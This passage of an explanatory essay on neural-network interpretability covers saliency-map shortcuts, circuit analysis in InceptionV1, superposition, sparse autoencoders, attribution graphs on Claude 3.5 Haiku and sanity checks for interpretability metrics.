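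They then tested the hypothesis from the heatmap by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Because the edited photographs confirmed the hypothesis, the case is convincing even to someone who distrusts LRP.

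The neural network also used a shortcut. It recognized some aeroplanes by the strips that pad a photograph out to a square, because the padding around aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The heatmaps showed this, but the researchers missed it when they looked through the maps one by one, and found it only after a computer had sorted them into clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no such explanation was available.

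Shortcuts are still common. A 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists them in fields from medical imaging, where models pick up on hospital identifiers, to language models. Heatmaps are much less useful for finding some other kinds of fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faulty models and checked which faults showed up in the heatmaps produced by 15 methods.

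One model learned to tell birds from dogs using photographs in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. It could then classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The maps emphasized the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, they had a structural similarity between 0.44 and 0.70 to an ideal map that gives the background all of the relevance, while random maps scored about zero.

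Wrong labels were harder to find. The researchers compared maps of the same training image from two models, one that had learned it with the right label and one with the wrong label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so a developer could hardly have used the maps to spot mislabelled images. For pictures unlike the training data, the results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A model trained on clothing and one trained on ordinary photographs could produce similar-looking maps for a picture of clothing, although for most methods the two rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated.

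Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background model highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers note that people may rely more on the heatmaps when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

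In the bird-and-dog experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know the shortcut in advance. It found attribution and two other kinds of explanation ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution methods also suggested shortcuts in models that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

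Nobody had known about the horse tag either, so heatmaps can lead to such discoveries. But the tag may have been an easy case because it sits in one corner, where a heatmap can highlight it and a person can recognize it as out of place. A blur covers much of the image and has no outline, so a map that correctly highlights the background gives little hint of what is wrong with it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They consider attribution useful for debugging, initial audits and deciding what to examine more closely, but not sufficient on its own to explain a model's internal computation. They think an account of the mechanism is needed for questions such as whether a model is hiding an intention or really lacks some ability, because behavioural tests can show that an ability is present but not that it is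 absent. They also note that attribution to hidden layers overlaps with mechanistic methods, so the boundary isn't sharp.

### How "mechanistic interpretability" got its name

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to make that boundary look sharper. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote two posts from 2024 in which Olah explains why. Many colleagues at Google Brain, where Olah worked at the time of the 2018 article, were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics that the work on circuits was different and deserved a second look. After starting the interpretability team at OpenAI, Olah used the term for the goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. The term first appeared publicly in the series of articles on circuits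 that began in 2020.

These are recollections from several years later, but they fit the 2018 article, in which Olah and his co-authors were already looking for something better than pixel maps. The recollections also suggest that the term was partly a way to get people to listen. The contrast made most sense in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers who studied language models were already examining individual neurons and hidden layers, and that the circuits researchers' methods largely continued that work when they turned to language in 2021.

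Many people now use the term more broadly, for any research that looks inside a model. Attribution has also come back. Researchers who call their work mechanistic use gradients to estimate which internal components matter for a behaviour, much as Olah and his co-authors did with the floppy-ear detector.

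## Does circuit analysis supply what heatmaps lack?

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) appeared two years after *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are a network's basic units. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and is often just one neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

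"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls all three of its claims speculative. It models the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

The article does not argue explicitly against saliency maps, but it examines the weights, which can show whether a circuit computes AND or OR. Olah and colleagues report finding circuits in a real network that compute AND, OR and XOR of high-level features.

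### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Their most thorough example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four come from testing what makes a neuron fire. When the researchers adjusted an image until the neuron fired strongly, they got curves. The ImageNet photographs that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle. It responded to synthetic curves near its own orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing while the detector for the next orientation started.

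The other three come from the weights. The weights leading into the neuron appear to implement a method for detecting curves. The later neurons that use its output detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the method, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

To see how weights can look like a method, take a curve detector and the simpler curve detectors in earlier layers that supply much of its input. Write $a_{k,p}$ for the activation of earlier detector $k$ at position $p$ in a window of 5 by 5 positions. Before its ReLU, the curve detector computes

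$$z = b + \sum_{k} \sum_{p} w_{k,p}\, a_{k,p}.$$

The 25 weights from an earlier detector with the same orientation form a picture of the curve, positive along the arc and zero or slightly negative elsewhere. The weights from an earlier detector with the opposite orientation are negative along the arc. So the neuron adds up short pieces of curve that line up along the arc and subtracts pieces that bend the other way. The other neurons in the family have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

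This account covers any image, unlike a heatmap, but it is still a simplification. The 25 weights are really the product of two successive steps, and the researchers ignored the ReLU between them. They also didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, and couldn't rule out that something other than a curve occasionally makes the neurons fire.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares handwritten curve detectors with the network's natural ones on synthetic curves. The handwritten detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Their network has around 50,000 weights, which a small program filled in, but it handles colours and textures less well than the original. The researchers had evidently understood the core of how the neurons detect curves, but not everything that training had added. Even so, rebuilding part of a network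 is a demanding test of an explanation, and nobody could do it from saliency maps.

### Testing a circuit by editing it

Olah and colleagues argued that circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. For example, InceptionV1 recognizes dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either. If that account is correct, damaging the right-facing pathway should make the network worse at recognizing animals that face right. The network did misclassify them when Olah's team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks.

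A heatmap can also lead to a testable prediction, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse photographs. But their prediction was about the input, and a circuit also lets researchers make predictions about the steps between input and output.

A statement about a circuit covers far less than the behaviour of the whole network, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that enough small statements would eventually add up to a large one. They also described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other family of simple detectors in several networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but had not compared networks systematically.

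### Superposition

Polysemantic neurons were a more serious obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately.

Olah and colleagues found a place where the network creates such a mixture. A neuron in one layer detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. The network then spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, leaving that layer with no pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

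A simplified version, invented here, shows how two neurons can hold three features. Suppose a left-facing dog produces the activations $(1,0)$, a right-facing dog $(0,1)$ and a car $(1,1)$. The next layer can then recover all three:

$$\text{left} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \quad \text{right} = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \quad \text{car} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1).$$

Each formula gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. But a picture of two dogs facing opposite ways also produces $(1,1)$, so the network would misclassify it as a car. Such collisions are milder in real layers, which have hundreds of neurons or more. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost so.

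### Do pictures of neurons mislead as well?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that saliency maps and single-neuron studies both rely on pictures that give people a feeling of understanding whether or not the pictures are accurate. They point out that heatmaps resemble the output of edge detection. A picture of what excites a neuron can also mislead. If a neuron responds to random static, its computed "ideal" image may be a plain grey square.

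Much of Leavitt and Morcos's evidence concerns class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response varies between categories. Experiments that removed selective neurons had given mixed results, so they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. They found that the networks largely did not need it and sometimes performed better without it. They also cite a language model in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment.

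This evidence is stronger against single neurons than against circuits. A curve detector need not be selective for any category, and *Zoom In* allowed from the start that a feature may be a combination of neurons. But one criticism does apply to circuits. Leavitt and Morcos wanted hypotheses about what a network needs, for instance that removing curve-selective neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects. The seven lines of evidence make a good case that the neurons detect curves and that later neurons use the result, but none measures how much the final label depends on it.

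### Sparse autoencoders

Leavitt and Morcos recommended studying properties spread across many neurons, and superposition gives another reason to do so. The difficulty is finding the right directions. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

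The dictionary often holds dozens of times more directions $d_j$ than the layer has neurons. In the standard version, training chooses the directions, and the rule for computing the amounts $z_j$, to minimize

$$\Big\| x - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes using many directions at once, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily.

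In the example with dogs and cars, suppose every direction has length 1. The autoencoder can describe $(1,1)$ as a left-facing dog plus a right-facing dog, with a penalty of $(1 + 1)\lambda = 2\lambda$, or as a single car direction, with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. The penalty favours the car because that description has the smaller total activation, whether or not the network itself uses the same units.

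### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to trace how a language model arrives at a particular word. Olah, by then at Anthropic, was on the team. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers move information between tokens, and their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs using sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

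Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a substitute model. For a given prompt, the researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, hold them fixed, and add error terms to make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then draw a graph of which features contributed to which. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

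where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which the input to $t$ changes with it.

This attribution method is gradient times input, which Olah and his co-authors also used in 2018. Here the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input, because the researchers have frozen or replaced everything nonlinear between one feature and the next. Attribution between features therefore has a clear meaning in the substitute model, but not necessarily in the original.

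Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A heatmap of the prompt could not have revealed the Texas step, because the word "Texas" is not in the prompt.

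The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led to completions that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers had grouped and labelled the features before measuring any of these effects. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the changes in the model's answers, because their intervention method can guarantee some of the predicted effects of one feature on another.

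### How much the graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. When the substitute for a smaller test model ran without the error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's on just half of a set of prompts chosen to leave out easy cases.

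The largest gap in circuit analysis is that it doesn't explain how attention patterns are formed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". It probably finds the word to copy by looking for what followed "Aunt" the last time. But the analysis holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph omits this step and only connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one. A heatmap that highlighted the earlier "Sally" would be about as informative.

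The graphs also omit inactive features by default, much as gradient times input gives no credit to a neuron that is off. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question may require knowing why the "can't answer" features are off, but the standard graph leaves them out.

The substitute may also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from exact. When they changed activations in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in the layers after that.

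*DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to the image generator FLUX.1, reports comparable accuracy in a related test. It also distinguishes a graph whose contributions add up correctly from one that correctly predicts what happens in the original model. Heatmaps had the same limitation, since one could satisfy completeness without correctly predicting the model's behavior.

### Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders

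Barez and colleagues list evaluation among the field's open problems and warn that partial or incorrect understanding of a model can create false confidence. They propose a common framework for judging mechanistic claims on five dimensions. A simpler first step is the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues used on heatmaps.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies of them with random weights. To score each feature, they had one language model describe what activates it, then measured how well a language model could use that description to pick out the text that activates it. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were close to chance only in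 a control where each token received a new random code every time it appeared.

One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. This resembles Yona and Greenfeld's point about random networks and MNIST digits. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers depended less on single tokens in trained models but stayed simple in random ones. So the autoencoders may well find something that training produced, but the usual score doesn't detect it.

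In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

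The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, restricting the dictionary directions to stay near their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, such an autoencoder scored 0.88 on how well a language model could describe its features, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. It matched or beat the normal one at editing facts in Gemma.

Directions kept "near" their starting points still had plenty of room to learn, however. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to the start. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The most worrying result came from a test of whether single features match concepts such as sentiment or programming language, in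 which completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Much like Adebayo and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates its methods, not as a verdict on the methods.

Korznikov and colleagues' editing test matters for attribution graphs because it resembles the swap of Texas for California. It replaces features of "Paris" with features of "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. If a partly random dictionary can pass this test, a successful swap is weak evidence that the features are the model's own units. The Dallas experiment is more convincing. In the editing test, a training procedure selects which features to swap, whereas Lindsey and colleagues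 fixed their groups of features in advance and saw different, sensible changes when they suppressed different groups. Korznikov and colleagues also did not test transcoders or claim that the same gaps would appear there, so it is unclear how far their result carries over.
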